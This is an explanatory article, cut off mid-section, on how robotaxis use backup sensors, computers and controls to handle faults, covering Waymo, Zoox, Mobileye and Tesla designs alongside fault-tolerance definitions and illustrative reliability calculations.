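# Backup sensors, computers and controls in robotaxis: how failover works and what the safety record shows

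## Why a car without a driver needs backup parts

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, with nobody in the driver's seat. Its hardware and software, together called the automated driving system, detect what is on the road, plan a path and operate the steering and brakes. Sensors, computers, power supplies, steering and brakes can all break while the car is moving, so developers install spare or overlapping ones, which engineers call redundancy. The automatic switch from a failed part to a working one is called failover.

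A car's main computer might stop working while the car is in the middle lane of a freeway at 65 miles per hour. In an ordinary car with driver assistance, the assistance cuts out, a warning sounds, and the driver, who should already be watching the road, keeps steering. The steering wheel and brake pedal still work, so the driver can take the next exit or drive home.

A computer failure is far more serious with nobody at the wheel. At about 29 meters per second, a car braking in its lane at a moderate 3 meters per second squared needs almost ten seconds and 140 meters to stop. During that time it still has to hold its lane, watch the traffic ahead and control its brakes, which it can't do if its only computer has failed. A driverless car therefore needs at least a second set of parts that can drive it for ten seconds. Reaching the shoulder takes longer and demands more of the backup, and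 finishing the trip demands more still.

### Driving, fallback and the stopped car

Most of the vocabulary for this comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering organization SAE International. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the 2026 text of the state's rules for autonomous vehicles, restates the main definitions and gives them legal force.

The *dynamic driving task* is all the real-time work of driving in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, spotting and recognizing objects, responding to them, planning maneuvers, and signaling. It doesn't include choosing the destination or scheduling the trip. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as certain roads, hours or weather.

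A *fallback* is the response when a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably, or when the car leaves its operational design domain. The malfunction can be in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, such as in a brake pump, and a partial loss of ability also counts. Under the California definition, a human user can perform the fallback by taking over the driving or by bringing the car to a *minimal risk condition*, which is "a stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The automated driving system has only the second option, so an automated fallback under this definition always ends in a stop. A robotaxi that switches to a spare computer and completes the trip has not performed a fallback, because it never lost its ability to drive.

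SAE's numbered levels of automation depend on who handles fallback. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when asked. At Level 4 the system handles its own fallback within its operational design domain, and at Level 5 it does so everywhere. Robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles.

These definitions are weak on where the car ends up. California's definition requires the car to be stable and stopped, but does not require it to reach a shoulder or parking space. The state has a separate term, immobilization, for a driverless car stuck in an active lane until a person retrieves or drives it. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, point out that J3016 lists stopping in lane as an example of a "failure mitigation strategy", which the standard distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk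 condition. A casual observer who saw a robotaxi stopped in a freeway lane could not tell which of the two had occurred.

The *minimal risk maneuver*, the driving that leads to the stop, can itself be dangerous. Brettin and colleagues argue that a car that stops without analyzing its surroundings has not performed such a maneuver, even if the stop turns out well. In earlier work, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the follower reacted, and concluded that under their assumptions this fallback could count as unsafe, and they expect it to be worse on freeways.

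### Four ways to respond to a fault

Engineers classify these outcomes as fail-safe, fail-degraded or fail-operational, but they have not used the terms consistently. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, reviewed twenty automotive publications that define such terms. Some authors called a system fail-operational if it kept a core function working long enough to reach a defined end state, while others required it to keep working in full. A developer who describes a car's steering as fail-operational could therefore mean that, after a fault, it will still get the passenger to the destination, or only to the side of the road.

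The taxonomy that Stolte and colleagues propose rests on a strict idea of a *safe state*: one in which the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". For a given combination of faults *f*, they assign the system a value *o(f)*. It is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still performs its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but has ceased to perform it, and −1 otherwise. Where the function continues, they compare the performance still available, *p*ₐ, with the nominal performance expected of a fault-free system, *p*ₙₒₘ. Applied to the freeway example, the regimes look like this:

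| Regime | Condition | The robotaxi after its main computer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o* = 1, *p*ₐ ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ | An equally capable spare takes over and the trip continues as planned |
| Fail-degraded | *o* = 1, *p*ₐ < *p*ₙₒₘ | A weaker spare drives on, more slowly or on fewer roads |
| Fail-safe | *o* = 0 | The car ends its trip and stops where it poses no unreasonable risk |
| Fail-unsafe | *o* = −1 | The car runs on without control, or stops somewhere too dangerous |

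The last row matters most for judging real robotaxis. A minimal risk condition is whatever stopped state the car's safety mechanisms bring about, and Stolte and colleagues note that its risk may exceed the accepted threshold. If it does, the state is not safe, and by their definitions the car has failed unsafely even though every backup worked as designed. Their worked example of a driverless car assumes that the minimal risk condition is safe, and they say that proving this for a particular operational design domain needs further research.

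The label also depends on whether it describes one part or the whole system. Their simpler example is a steering system with no mechanical link to a steering wheel, in which two electric motors push the same steering rack. Motor A develops a fault and stops applying torque. Taken alone, the motor has failed safely. If motor B can supply all the torque the car nominally needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B supplies less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B can't supply even that much, the car is unsafe even though motor A failed safely.

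Safe Halt, a system developed in the German research project UNICAR*agil*, shows how a driverless car might cope with losing its main driving function. During normal operation, the main function continuously sends out the trajectory the car is following and an emergency path with a maximum speed for each point. Safe Halt, which is separate, combines the emergency path with a list of obstacles from its own independent sensing to calculate a speed profile that avoids a collision. A selector monitors the health of the subsystems and, if the main function fails, passes Safe Halt's trajectory to the steering and brakes.

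This backup is much smaller than a complete second driving system. It follows a path that the main function chose before failing and adjusts only the speed. In the design as described, it can stop short of an obstacle but cannot plan a new path around it. Stolte and colleagues require the selector itself to be fail-operational, since a broken selector could prevent a working backup from taking over.

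They also insist that a regime applies only to specified faults. The car industry commonly assumes that faults happen one at a time, but a car that can handle each fault alone may not handle two together. Just 20 distinct faults can form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of all sizes, and a label given to the entire system is invalid if even one combination isn't covered. They concede that their scheme is mainly theoretical, and that it may not be practical to divide the failures of a real, complex car into separate faults. The scheme is still a useful reminder to ask, of any claim of redundancy, which faults the system is fail-operational after.

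### Broken parts and bad judgment

All of this concerns faults, which are abnormal conditions that can make a part fail, such as a camera going dark. A car can also behave dangerously when every part is working. For example, the camera may deliver a clear picture, but the software may mistake a person crouching by the curb for a bag of trash. This is a *performance limitation*. ISO 26262 covers faults under the heading of functional safety, and ISO 21448 covers performance limitations under the heading of safety of the intended functionality. California requires evidence on both in a developer's safety case, the structured argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk.

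Backup parts help much less with limitations, where nothing is broken, than with faults. A second computer running the same software on the same picture will make the same mistake. Failover won't begin either, because the car's self-checks won't find a failure. Some cases are harder to classify. Fog can block a camera's view without damaging the camera, but the car still loses the use of that sensor, as it would if a cable were cut.

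*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how automated cars plan for trouble, describes a similar divide. Researchers mostly handle internal faults reactively, with the system detecting a fault and then triggering a response that engineers prepared in advance, such as turning on the backup. For uncertainty about other road users, they increasingly have the car plan for several possible futures at once and delay committing to one. The reactive approach is simpler, but it assumes that the car knows, or can reliably infer, that something has broken, because an undetected fault won't trigger the switch to a backup.

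### Two of the same, or two different

Redundancy can mean duplication, a second copy of the same part, or diversity (also called diverse redundancy), a different kind of part that can do some of the same work. The cars of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, have both. The onboard computer uses duplication, with two custom processors that can each take over if the other goes offline, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026). The sensors that feed the processors are diverse, with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars.

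Cameras record fine detail and color, including the text on street signs, but depend on light. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and works more reliably than cameras in the dark. Radar also measures distance, using reflected radio waves, and is good at measuring how fast other vehicles are moving.

An identical copy can replace the original completely, so duplication is the natural way to achieve fail-operational behavior. Its weakness is common-cause failure, in which one cause, such as a software bug, disables both copies. Waymo's computer sheds heat through the car battery's liquid cooling system, according to SiliconANGLE, so a cooling fault could in principle affect both processors. Different kinds of sensors are less likely to fail together, and they may also catch each other's misreadings, so diversity offers some protection against performance limitations. But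 one kind of sensor cannot fully replace another. A car that loses its lidar cannot get the same measurements from its cameras, so it is more likely to continue with fail-degraded driving or stop.

A remote human assistant may advise a stuck car or tell it to stop, but does not steer or brake it. In the freeway example, the equipment on board therefore has to handle the first ten seconds.

### Who runs these cars, and how many

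By late 2026 this affected thousands of cars. Waymo is the largest American operator. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that it had 4,000 vehicles in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) gives a range of 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles across 15 metropolitan areas. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, according to state data analyzed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Nearly half of its miles carried no passenger, so a car will often be empty when it breaks down.

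Tesla's driverless robotaxis are harder to count. *Robotaxi，光会“开车”还不够* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that Texas had 319 Tesla Cybercabs registered on October 8. A registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers without a driver, though.

The Chinese fleets are similar in size to Waymo's or somewhat smaller. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis and aimed to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). All three of its newest models were in fully driverless commercial service. WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026), but that total does not separate out the cars that run with nobody aboard. Baidu's Apollo Go covered about 34 million autonomous kilometers in the third quarter and was operating or testing in 30 cities by October, according to 杨's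 *百度Q3财报* (2026).

A fault that is rare in one car can be frequent in a large fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that a car's main computer fails once in ten years of service. A private owner might never experience a failure, but a fleet of 4,000 cars would have about one a day, and a fleet of 20,000 would have five or six.

### What could show that the backups work

Developers' documents can show which backup parts a car carries and what its designers want to happen after a fault, but they are poor evidence of how often the car responds as designed. Reliability calculations estimate how much a second part lowers the chance of losing a function. Their accuracy depends on their assumptions about whether faults are detected and whether a single cause can disable both parts. Cost models estimate the price of the extra hardware, which can affect which parts a developer might drop.

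The best evidence of cause and effect comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately disable a part and watch what the car does, usually in simulation or on a test track. Crash reports, recalls and state records cover whole fleets on public roads, but a good overall crash rate is not enough to determine how much the backups contributed. Individual incidents provide details that the totals leave out, such as which part failed, what took over, and whether the car kept driving, stopped safely or stopped unsafely.

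## Backup sensors: what developers disclose

When mud covers a robotaxi's front camera, the car has to detect the problem, try to clean the lens, stop relying on the obscured image and work out whether its other sensors are good enough for it to keep driving. Developers describe parts of this sequence in safety reports and engineering blogs, and the rest can be inferred from general engineering practice. Waymo has published a lot, but its fullest accounts of how it handles faults date from 2020, when nearly all its passenger cars were Chrysler minivans with an older set of sensors.

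### From a fault to a response

Failover starts with self-tests. A computer typically checks that each sensor's data arrive on time, that the sensor's temperature and voltage are normal, and that its readings change when the car moves. Waymo's system runs thousands of checks every second, according to the company's *Safety Report* (2020), which does not list them. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also monitors its hardware and software in real time, according to Popov, a journalist at the trade site EVMagz.

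A blocked sensor is harder to detect than a failed one because its electronics still work. Engineers can look for part of the camera image that stays the same while the scene around it moves, or for lidar pulses that bounce back from almost no distance. Waymo (2022) described a related technique that uses raindrops on its sensors' windows to classify the weather.

Waymo has disclosed more about sensor cleaning, which avoids the need for failover when it works. In a post about fog, Waymo (2021) listed water-repellent films, shaped airflow, a pulsed air puffer and wipers. Its newer cars also have heating elements. According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the cleaning system is meant to let the car keep serving riders "without needing to pull over".

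A sensor can also send clear, timely data that are wrong. If a knock turns a camera by one degree, an object 100 meters away appears about 1.7 meters out of place, nearly half a lane. Comparing the camera with another sensor or a map can reveal the error. Waymo documents this kind of cross-check for its inertial measurement systems, which track the car's own motion with accelerometers and gyroscopes. Each car has two, and either can take over if a check finds a fault in the other. A disagreement between the two doesn't alone show which is wrong, but Waymo's systems also use wheel speeds, GPS, maps, lidar and radar, which could help identify the faulty one. Cross-checks between cameras and lidar are general engineering practice. For example, software can test whether the lidar points from a parked van line up with the van in the camera image.

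Once the system identifies a bad input, it has to keep that input out of its decisions, which engineers call isolation. Zoox asks for a deep understanding of isolation in a job advertisement, *Senior/Staff System Engineer*. If each sensor produces its own list of objects, the software can ignore one list. Isolation is harder when a neural network combines the raw data. A network that has always received 13 camera pictures may behave unpredictably when one turns black, unless its developers trained it with pictures missing. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a custom chip that runs such networks on raw lidar, radar and camera data, but does not explain how they handle a missing stream.

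The car can then drive on if its remaining sensors reach far enough ahead for its speed. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, give the principle: highway driving requires a longer forward sensing range than residential streets with a limit of 25 miles per hour. A rough calculation shows how much longer. A car that travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then brakes at rate *a* needs a clear view of

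*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

A car that takes one second to react and brakes at a moderate 3 meters per second squared needs about 170 meters to stop from 65 miles per hour and 32 meters from 25. If a fault cut its reliable sensor range to 60 meters, it would have to slow to about 36 miles per hour. That speed would be fine on many city streets but dangerous on a freeway, where the car should probably leave at the next exit.

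Waymo wrote in *Meet the 6th-generation Waymo Driver*, its 2024 introduction to its current sensors, that it builds "significant margins" into the sensors' capabilities. A sensor that loses some of its range in rain may therefore still reach far enough for the car's speed, which makes slowing down less necessary.

Webb and colleagues write that the system must detect any sensor failure, then either end the trip safely or have enough redundancy to maintain sufficient performance. The system compares the risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place. After a mild loss of performance, the driving software stays in control and can take the car somewhere like a side street to wait for roadside assistance. After a "severe and total system failure", lower-level computers apply the brakes. According to Waymo's *Safety Report*, a car caught in a sudden snowstorm should come to a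 safe stop until conditions improve. Neither source gives thresholds, such as how many cameras a car can lose before it must pull over.

### How far Waymo's sensors can replace one another

Waymo's sixth-generation cars have 23 cameras, lidars and radars, down from 40 on the fifth generation. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* gives the counts for each type, which appear below with what the other types could supply if that type failed.

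| Sensor | Fifth generation | Sixth generation | What the other types can supply | What they cannot fully replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 29 | 13 | Position and movement of obstacles | Colors of traffic lights, text on signs |
| Lidar | 5 | 4 | Distances measured by radar or estimated from pictures | Detailed 3D measurement, especially in the dark |
| Radar | 6 | 6 | Positions from lidar, speeds worked out from successive frames | Direct measurement of speed, reach in fog and heavy rain |

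Nearly all the sensors Waymo removed were cameras. In a February 2026 post, *Beginning fully autonomous operations with the 6th-generation Waymo Driver*, the company attributes the reduction to new 17-megapixel cameras, which can cover the car's surroundings with fewer units than 5- or 8-megapixel ones. Waymo said in 2024 that it had kept its "safety-critical redundancies" while reducing the number of sensors and the cost. That may be true, but each camera now makes up about 8 percent of the camera total instead of 3 percent, so losing one could take away more of the view unless Waymo increased the overlap between neighboring cameras.

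Different types of sensor overlap most near the car. Waymo places short-range lidars to back up the cameras and measure accurate distances to the objects in their images, which matters for judging the gap to a cyclist or an opening car door. There may be less backup farther away. Waymo says its new sensors have overlapping views up to 500 meters but doesn't give separate figures for each type. Its help page *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads*, which covers the fifth generation, gives a range of up to 300 meters for lidar and more than 500 meters for cameras. Lidar on those cars therefore could not confirm a camera's detection of a pedestrian 400 meters away.

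Lidar and radar can only partly replace cameras. For example, neither measures the color of a traffic light. Waymo's detailed maps record where traffic lights are, so a car that lost its forward cameras could still locate an upcoming light, but it could not determine whether the light was red. Other cars' movements would be an unreliable guide because those cars might be running the light. The only good backup is another camera that covers the same signal. Without one, the sensible response is to stop before the junction or take a route with no signals.

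Waymo's descriptions of its sensors can seem contradictory. Its February 2026 post says that lidar and radar provide "the necessary redundancy" when a camera's view is limited. But according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told an audience that the different types of sensor are "not backups to each other". Each type has its own encoder, the part of a neural network that turns raw data into a more useful form, and the system then combines the results into a single view of the world. The two statements are consistent if Dolgov was describing normal driving, in which all the sensors contribute all the time, and the post was describing what remains when one is impaired.

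Dolgov also gave a rare public example of a car continuing to drive after it lost a sensor. A tree branch got stuck on a Waymo, and the wipers couldn't remove it, so the car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. The car did more than stop safely, but the example doesn't show that it could have finished a passenger's trip. Electrek didn't report which sensor the branch blocked, whether the car slowed down or whether anyone was aboard.

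### Overlapping pods on the Zoox robotaxi

Zoox also combines cameras, lidar and radar. Its robotaxi carries identical sensor pods at its four corners, each with a 270-degree field of view, according to Driving Vision News' *Zoox Details 360° Vision System for Robotaxis* (2026). At least two pods, and often three, cover each area around the vehicle. If dirt or a hardware fault disables one pod, the others still cover its area.

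In a view from above, the vehicle's body blocks a quarter of the area around each pod. Both front pods cover the road straight ahead, both left pods cover the left side, and three pods cover the area diagonally out from each corner. If the front-left pod fails, the front-right pod still covers the road ahead. One splash from a truck might dirty both front pods, and losing both would, on this simplified picture, leave a strip directly in front of the vehicle that neither rear pod could cover.

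Zoox describes the vehicle as fail-operational. Popov reports that it can navigate safely with one sensor obstructed or broken. His example of a failed battery ends with the vehicle pulling over, however, so Zoox appears to count a safe stop as fail-operational. It isn't clear how far the remaining sensors reach. Driving Vision News gives the system's normal range as 150 meters in all directions, while Zoox (2025) gave 200 meters in a letter to a California regulator.

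The same mix of sensors is common elsewhere in the industry. Teslarati reported that Uber's chief executive said all of the company's robotaxi partners, which include Baidu and Pony AI, use cameras, radar and lidar. The statement does not show what their cars do when a sensor fails.

### Mobileye's two separate channels

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, objects to combining data from all the sensors into one view. It has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, according to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*. Its production design puts both systems in the same car. Each system has to detect everything that matters and build its own complete model of the surroundings. The camera system is the main one, and the radar-lidar system adds safety.

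Electronics360 reports that the car also applies Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's mathematical rules for safe driving, to each model separately. This makes an error in one model less likely to affect the other.

Mobileye argues that keeping the sensor channels separate makes the system much easier to test. It estimates that developers of a car that fuses its sensors first would need hundreds of millions of hours of data to validate every software update, while tens of thousands of hours are enough to show that a separate channel is accurate enough. This is because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If each channel makes a dangerous mistake in one hour out of 10,000, and the mistakes are unrelated, both will make one in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. In a quote on Mobileye's blog, chief executive Amnon Shashua compares this to carrying an iPhone and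 an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash together.

The multiplication relies heavily on the two channels failing independently. Suppose that snow or heavy spray causes both channels to miss the same obstacle in one hour out of a million. Joint failures would then happen about 100 times as often as the simple calculation predicts. Testing each channel separately for tens of thousands of hours would not show how often this happens.

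The backup may also be less complete for traffic lights than the name True Redundancy suggests. If neither radar nor lidar can measure a signal's color, the radar-lidar channel needs another source for it. Mobileye says in its summary that both channels sense all elements of the environment, but it doesn't name such a source.

Shashua also claims that a car with independent channels can continue safely after one fails, whereas a car with low-level fusion "needs to cease driving immediately". If he means any sensor failure, the Waymo with the branch is a counterexample, because it has fused sensors and kept going. But a branch on one sensor is a much smaller loss than the failure of every camera at once, which Mobileye's design is meant to handle. Waymo's example doesn't show how its cars would cope with that larger failure.

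Mobileye's public demonstration didn't test it either. In 2022 its parent company, Intel, released a 40-minute unedited video of a prototype driving through Jerusalem at night with both channels. The car made unprotected left turns and avoided jaywalkers, according to Intel's *Mobileye AVs Now Driving with Full Sensing Suite*. This is evidence that the combined system could handle difficult traffic, but Intel described no channel failure during the drive and wrote only that the design was "believed" to go longer between failures.

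### Tesla's cameras

Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound, in 2022. Its Cybercab has eight cameras and no lidar or radar, and a neural network processes the video, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*.

In a camera-only car, one camera may be able to take over from another that covers the same area, and unlike a lidar, the backup camera can read a traffic light. The design also has fewer parts that can break, and its developers don't have to keep cameras aligned with other types of sensor. But darkness or a low sun can degrade the images from every camera that covers the road ahead, and the car has no lidar or radar to fall back on.

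According to Crypto News Navigator, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, argued in January 2026 that self-driving is an AI problem, not a sensor problem. He reasoned that people drive with their eyes, so a car should manage with cameras. Dolgov agrees that cameras could be enough to roughly match human drivers, but contends that a system with weak sensors stops improving before it becomes much safer than people.

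The comparison with human eyes is also incomplete, because a driver can lean sideways to see around a leaf stuck to the windshield and a fixed camera can't. If a lens is blocked, a camera-only car depends on cleaning it or on another camera with an overlapping view. Elluswamy's argument is about what a good picture makes possible, and it doesn't settle how the car should respond when it loses that picture.

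### When sensors disagree

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claims that adding other types of sensor makes a car more dangerous. In an August 2025 post quoted by Electrek (2025), he asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He called this problem sensor contention and wrote that the ambiguity increases risk.

He is right that a second sensor forces developers to choose a rule. Imagine sensors that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and report a pedestrian in one empty scene out of 1,000, with unrelated errors. The results depend on what it takes to trigger the brakes:

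| Braking rule | Misses per million pedestrians | False alarms per million empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two sensors, brake if either detects someone | 1 | About 2,000 |
| Two sensors, brake only if both do | About 2,000 | 1 |
| Three sensors, brake if at least two do | About 3 | About 3 |

Combining two sensors with a simple rule always makes one kind of error worse. False alarms matter because a car that brakes hard for nothing can be hit from behind. A poor second sensor worsens the trade-off. For example, a radar with coarse resolution may be unable to tell a bridge from a stopped truck beneath it.

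A third sensor allows a majority vote, which reduces both kinds of error. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, use such a vote to explain the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams. In their simplified example, a camera, a lidar and a radar face 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them. Allowing for the uncertainty in such a small sample, they estimate the sensors' chances of a miss as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The vote fails when at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian, which has a probability of

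*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

That is about one pedestrian in 90,000. Werling and colleagues calculate that testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 stops without a miss to reach the same estimate, or 100 times as much data. They chose the numbers for illustration and assumed that the sensors fail independently, so the result is not a measurement of BMW's cars. The example shows that a car can still reach a decision when its sensors disagree.

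Fusion can also combine the sensors' estimates instead of choosing one. Suppose a camera estimates that a stopped car is 50 meters away, with a typical error of 5 meters, and lidar estimates 48 meters, with a typical error of 0.1 meters. A standard method weights each estimate by one divided by the square of its typical error, so lidar counts 2,500 times as much and the combined estimate is almost exactly 48 meters. The software can still rely on the camera for color.

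The formula can give a wrong distance if a sensor is less accurate than the software assumes. If a faulty lidar reports 80 meters, the result is almost exactly 80, and the car may brake too late. But 80 is six typical errors away from the camera's estimate, which is very unlikely if both sensors are working properly. A well-designed system would treat the discrepancy as a warning, slow down and look for more evidence. A car with only the faulty lidar would have the same wrong distance and no camera estimate to compare it with.

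Musk's argument is weak because removing a sensor ends its disagreements with the others but leaves their errors in place. Cameras with overlapping views can also disagree with one another. Tesla and Waymo both use neural networks that learn from data how to combine conflicting inputs, so neither design has to favor the same sensor every time. Musk's concern still has some force, because engineers may find it difficult to predict how a learned system will resolve a conflict it has rarely encountered. That is a reason to test fused systems carefully, but it doesn't show that cameras alone are safer.

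Neither company has published evidence that settles the matter. Musk wrote that Tesla turned off its cars' radars to increase safety, but his post gave no figures. Tesla engineers had reportedly tried to persuade him to keep radar. Musk also claimed that sensor contention kept Waymo's cars from driving on highways. Futurism pointed out at the time that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel. By February 2026, Waymo's fully autonomous mileage included driving on an expanding network of freeways.

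Waymo's public case for several types of sensor consists largely of selected examples. Dolgov showed a Phoenix dust storm in which the camera picture was almost useless but lidar clearly picked out a pedestrian at the roadside. He also showed people climbing over a concrete barrier onto a road at night. Contrary Research, an investment research publisher, describes a few similar cases that Waymo presented at a Google conference in May 2025. These examples are good evidence that lidar can supply information a camera lacks, but they can't establish how often this happens or how often an additional sensor causes a mistake.

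Overall crash rates don't isolate the effect of the sensors either. Electrek contrasts Waymo's figure of 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers with a Tesla crash rate about three times the human one, but the two companies also differ in their software, maps and operating areas. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo executive, told Fortune (2025) that nobody could compare the two systems statistically because they lacked comparable safety metrics. Tests that remove one sensor and keep everything else the same come closer to isolating its effect.

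### Rates and times that remain private

When companies describe their sensors, they don't say how often each type fails. Even if each sensor failed only once in ten years, a fleet of 4,000 cars with 23 sensors each would have about 25 failures a day. The real rate could be far lower or higher, and dirt or ice would also temporarily block some sensors.

Developers also don't disclose how long it takes to switch to a backup sensor. A system that runs thousands of checks per second may still wait for several bad readings before it excludes a sensor, so that it doesn't react to every brief glitch. If a camera takes ten pictures a second and the software waits for five bad ones, detection alone takes half a second. A car at 65 miles per hour travels about 15 meters in that time.

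The companies also don't publish how often failover happens or what follows it. In Waymo's branch incident, a car drove back to its depot with a blocked sensor, but one incident can't establish how often cars manage this. A useful record would count all sensor faults and blockages, grouped by whether the car finished its trip, pulled over, or stopped in a traffic lane.

Some of these figures may already exist inside the companies. Zoox (2026) has published the framework it uses to decide whether its vehicles are safe. Hazard analysis identifies risks, and a quantitative assessment adds up those that remain. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) compares this to showing the work on a math problem. In another job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Systems Engineer, Fail-Operational for Autonomous Robotaxi Operations*, Zoox seeks someone to develop metrics for how well its robotaxis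 keep operating after faults.

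## Backup computers, power, steering and brakes: what developers disclose

Even with every sensor working, a robotaxi cannot drive if its computer freezes or its steering motor loses power. An instruction to turn the wheels travels from a computer through a network cable and a motor controller to a motor, and the computer, controller and motor all need power. A failure at any point stops the instruction, so a backup computer is useful only if it can still reach working steering and brakes.

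### How a second computer takes over

The simplest way to detect a failed computer is a heartbeat, a short message that the computer sends at fixed intervals, perhaps every 20 milliseconds. If several in a row are missing, a monitor treats the computer as failed.

Heartbeats can be misleading because the small program that sends them may keep running after the driving software has frozen. Engineers can detect such a freeze by having each heartbeat carry a number that the computer produces only after it finishes its latest plan. They also set deadlines. If the steering controller is supposed to receive a new path every 100 milliseconds, a path that arrives after 300 counts as a fault, even if it was a good one, because the traffic has since moved.

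A computer can also send wrong answers on time, so engineers compare outputs to catch errors. Many safety chips contain two processor cores that run the same instructions in lockstep, with a circuit that checks whether their results match. Comparing two entire driving computers is harder because they may process the same camera image a few milliseconds apart and plan paths that differ by a few centimeters, though both paths are fine. The comparison therefore needs some tolerance, but a loose tolerance will let small errors through.

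Predictable software makes late or mismatched results easier to interpret. ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), live notes from an engineering conference, describes a custom Waymo chip that runs long, fixed sequences of instructions with no branches. Such a program takes nearly the same time on every run, so a late result probably means something is wrong. Waymo's engineers presented the design as a way to run neural networks efficiently, not as a failover feature.

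Once a check finds that a computer has failed, the car has to stop it from sending commands. Otherwise, a faulty unit that restarts itself could send steering commands that conflict with those from its replacement. The car can cut the unit's power, disconnect it from the network or have the steering and brake controllers reject its messages.

A broken cable between two healthy computers creates a similar danger. Each stops receiving the other's heartbeat, so both might take command. The steering and brake controllers can prevent this with a fixed rule that they follow computer A while its messages are valid and on time, and computer B otherwise. The controllers also have to switch together, or the car could steer along one computer's path while braking for the other's.

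To take over, a backup computer needs the car's current position and speed, and a list of what is around it. A computer that has been running all along already has this information, but one starting cold might need 30 seconds to boot, during which a car at 65 miles per hour would travel about 870 meters.

### How long a gap the car can tolerate

Suppose the monitor waits for three missed heartbeats, 20 milliseconds apart, and isolating the failed computer and transferring command takes another 40 milliseconds. No computer controls the car for those 100 milliseconds, in which it travels 2.9 meters at 65 miles per hour (29 meters per second).

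How much this matters depends on what the wheels do during the gap. If they stay pointed straight ahead as the road begins to curve, the car drifts sideways by about

*y* = *s*²/2*R*

where *s* is the distance traveled and *R* is the radius of the curve. The results for a radius of 500 meters, which is fairly tight for a freeway, are:

| Gap in control | Distance traveled at 65 mph | Sideways drift |
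|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 2.9 m | 0.8 cm |
| 500 milliseconds | 14.5 m | 21 cm |
| 1 second | 29 m | 84 cm |
| 2 seconds | 58 m | 3.4 m |

A car 2 meters wide in the middle of a 3.7-meter lane has 85 centimeters to spare on each side. It would hardly move within its lane during a 100-millisecond gap but would reach the line after one second. A steering controller that stores the last good path and keeps following it could cover a longer gap, as long as nothing unexpected happened ahead.

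A wrong command is more dangerous than no command. If a bad steering command accelerates the car sideways at 3 meters per second squared for half a second, the car moves 38 centimeters sideways and is then drifting toward the next lane at 1.5 meters per second. An equally strong correction takes another half second to stop that motion, and by then the car has moved 75 centimeters. On the curve above, the car drifts only 21 centimeters during half a second without commands. Engineers therefore often design a computer to shut itself off when its internal checks fail, so that it sends no commands rather than wrong ones.

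### Standby, pairs and votes

A standby computer takes over driving only when the main one fails. It can be small and cheap if it only has to stop the car. But it may develop a fault that nobody notices until the car needs it, so the car has to test it regularly.

Two active computers do real work all the time, which exposes many faults early. As with two sensors, problems arise when their outputs conflict. Braking whenever either computer commands it is cautious but causes some needless stops, and no equivalent rule exists for steering left or right. A pair therefore works best if each computer can detect its own faults and shut down, leaving the other in control.

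Three computers can settle a disagreement by majority vote, as three sensors can. The vote takes place on every command, so a failure causes almost no gap in control. But a third computer adds 50 percent to the hardware, power and cooling of a pair, and the component that counts the votes needs a backup too. Once one computer has failed, the remaining two can't settle a disagreement by majority vote. Voting also can't correct an error that all three computers produce.

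Waymo and Zoox both describe pairs, though the two members of a pair don't always have the same abilities.

### Waymo's change from a spare to a pair

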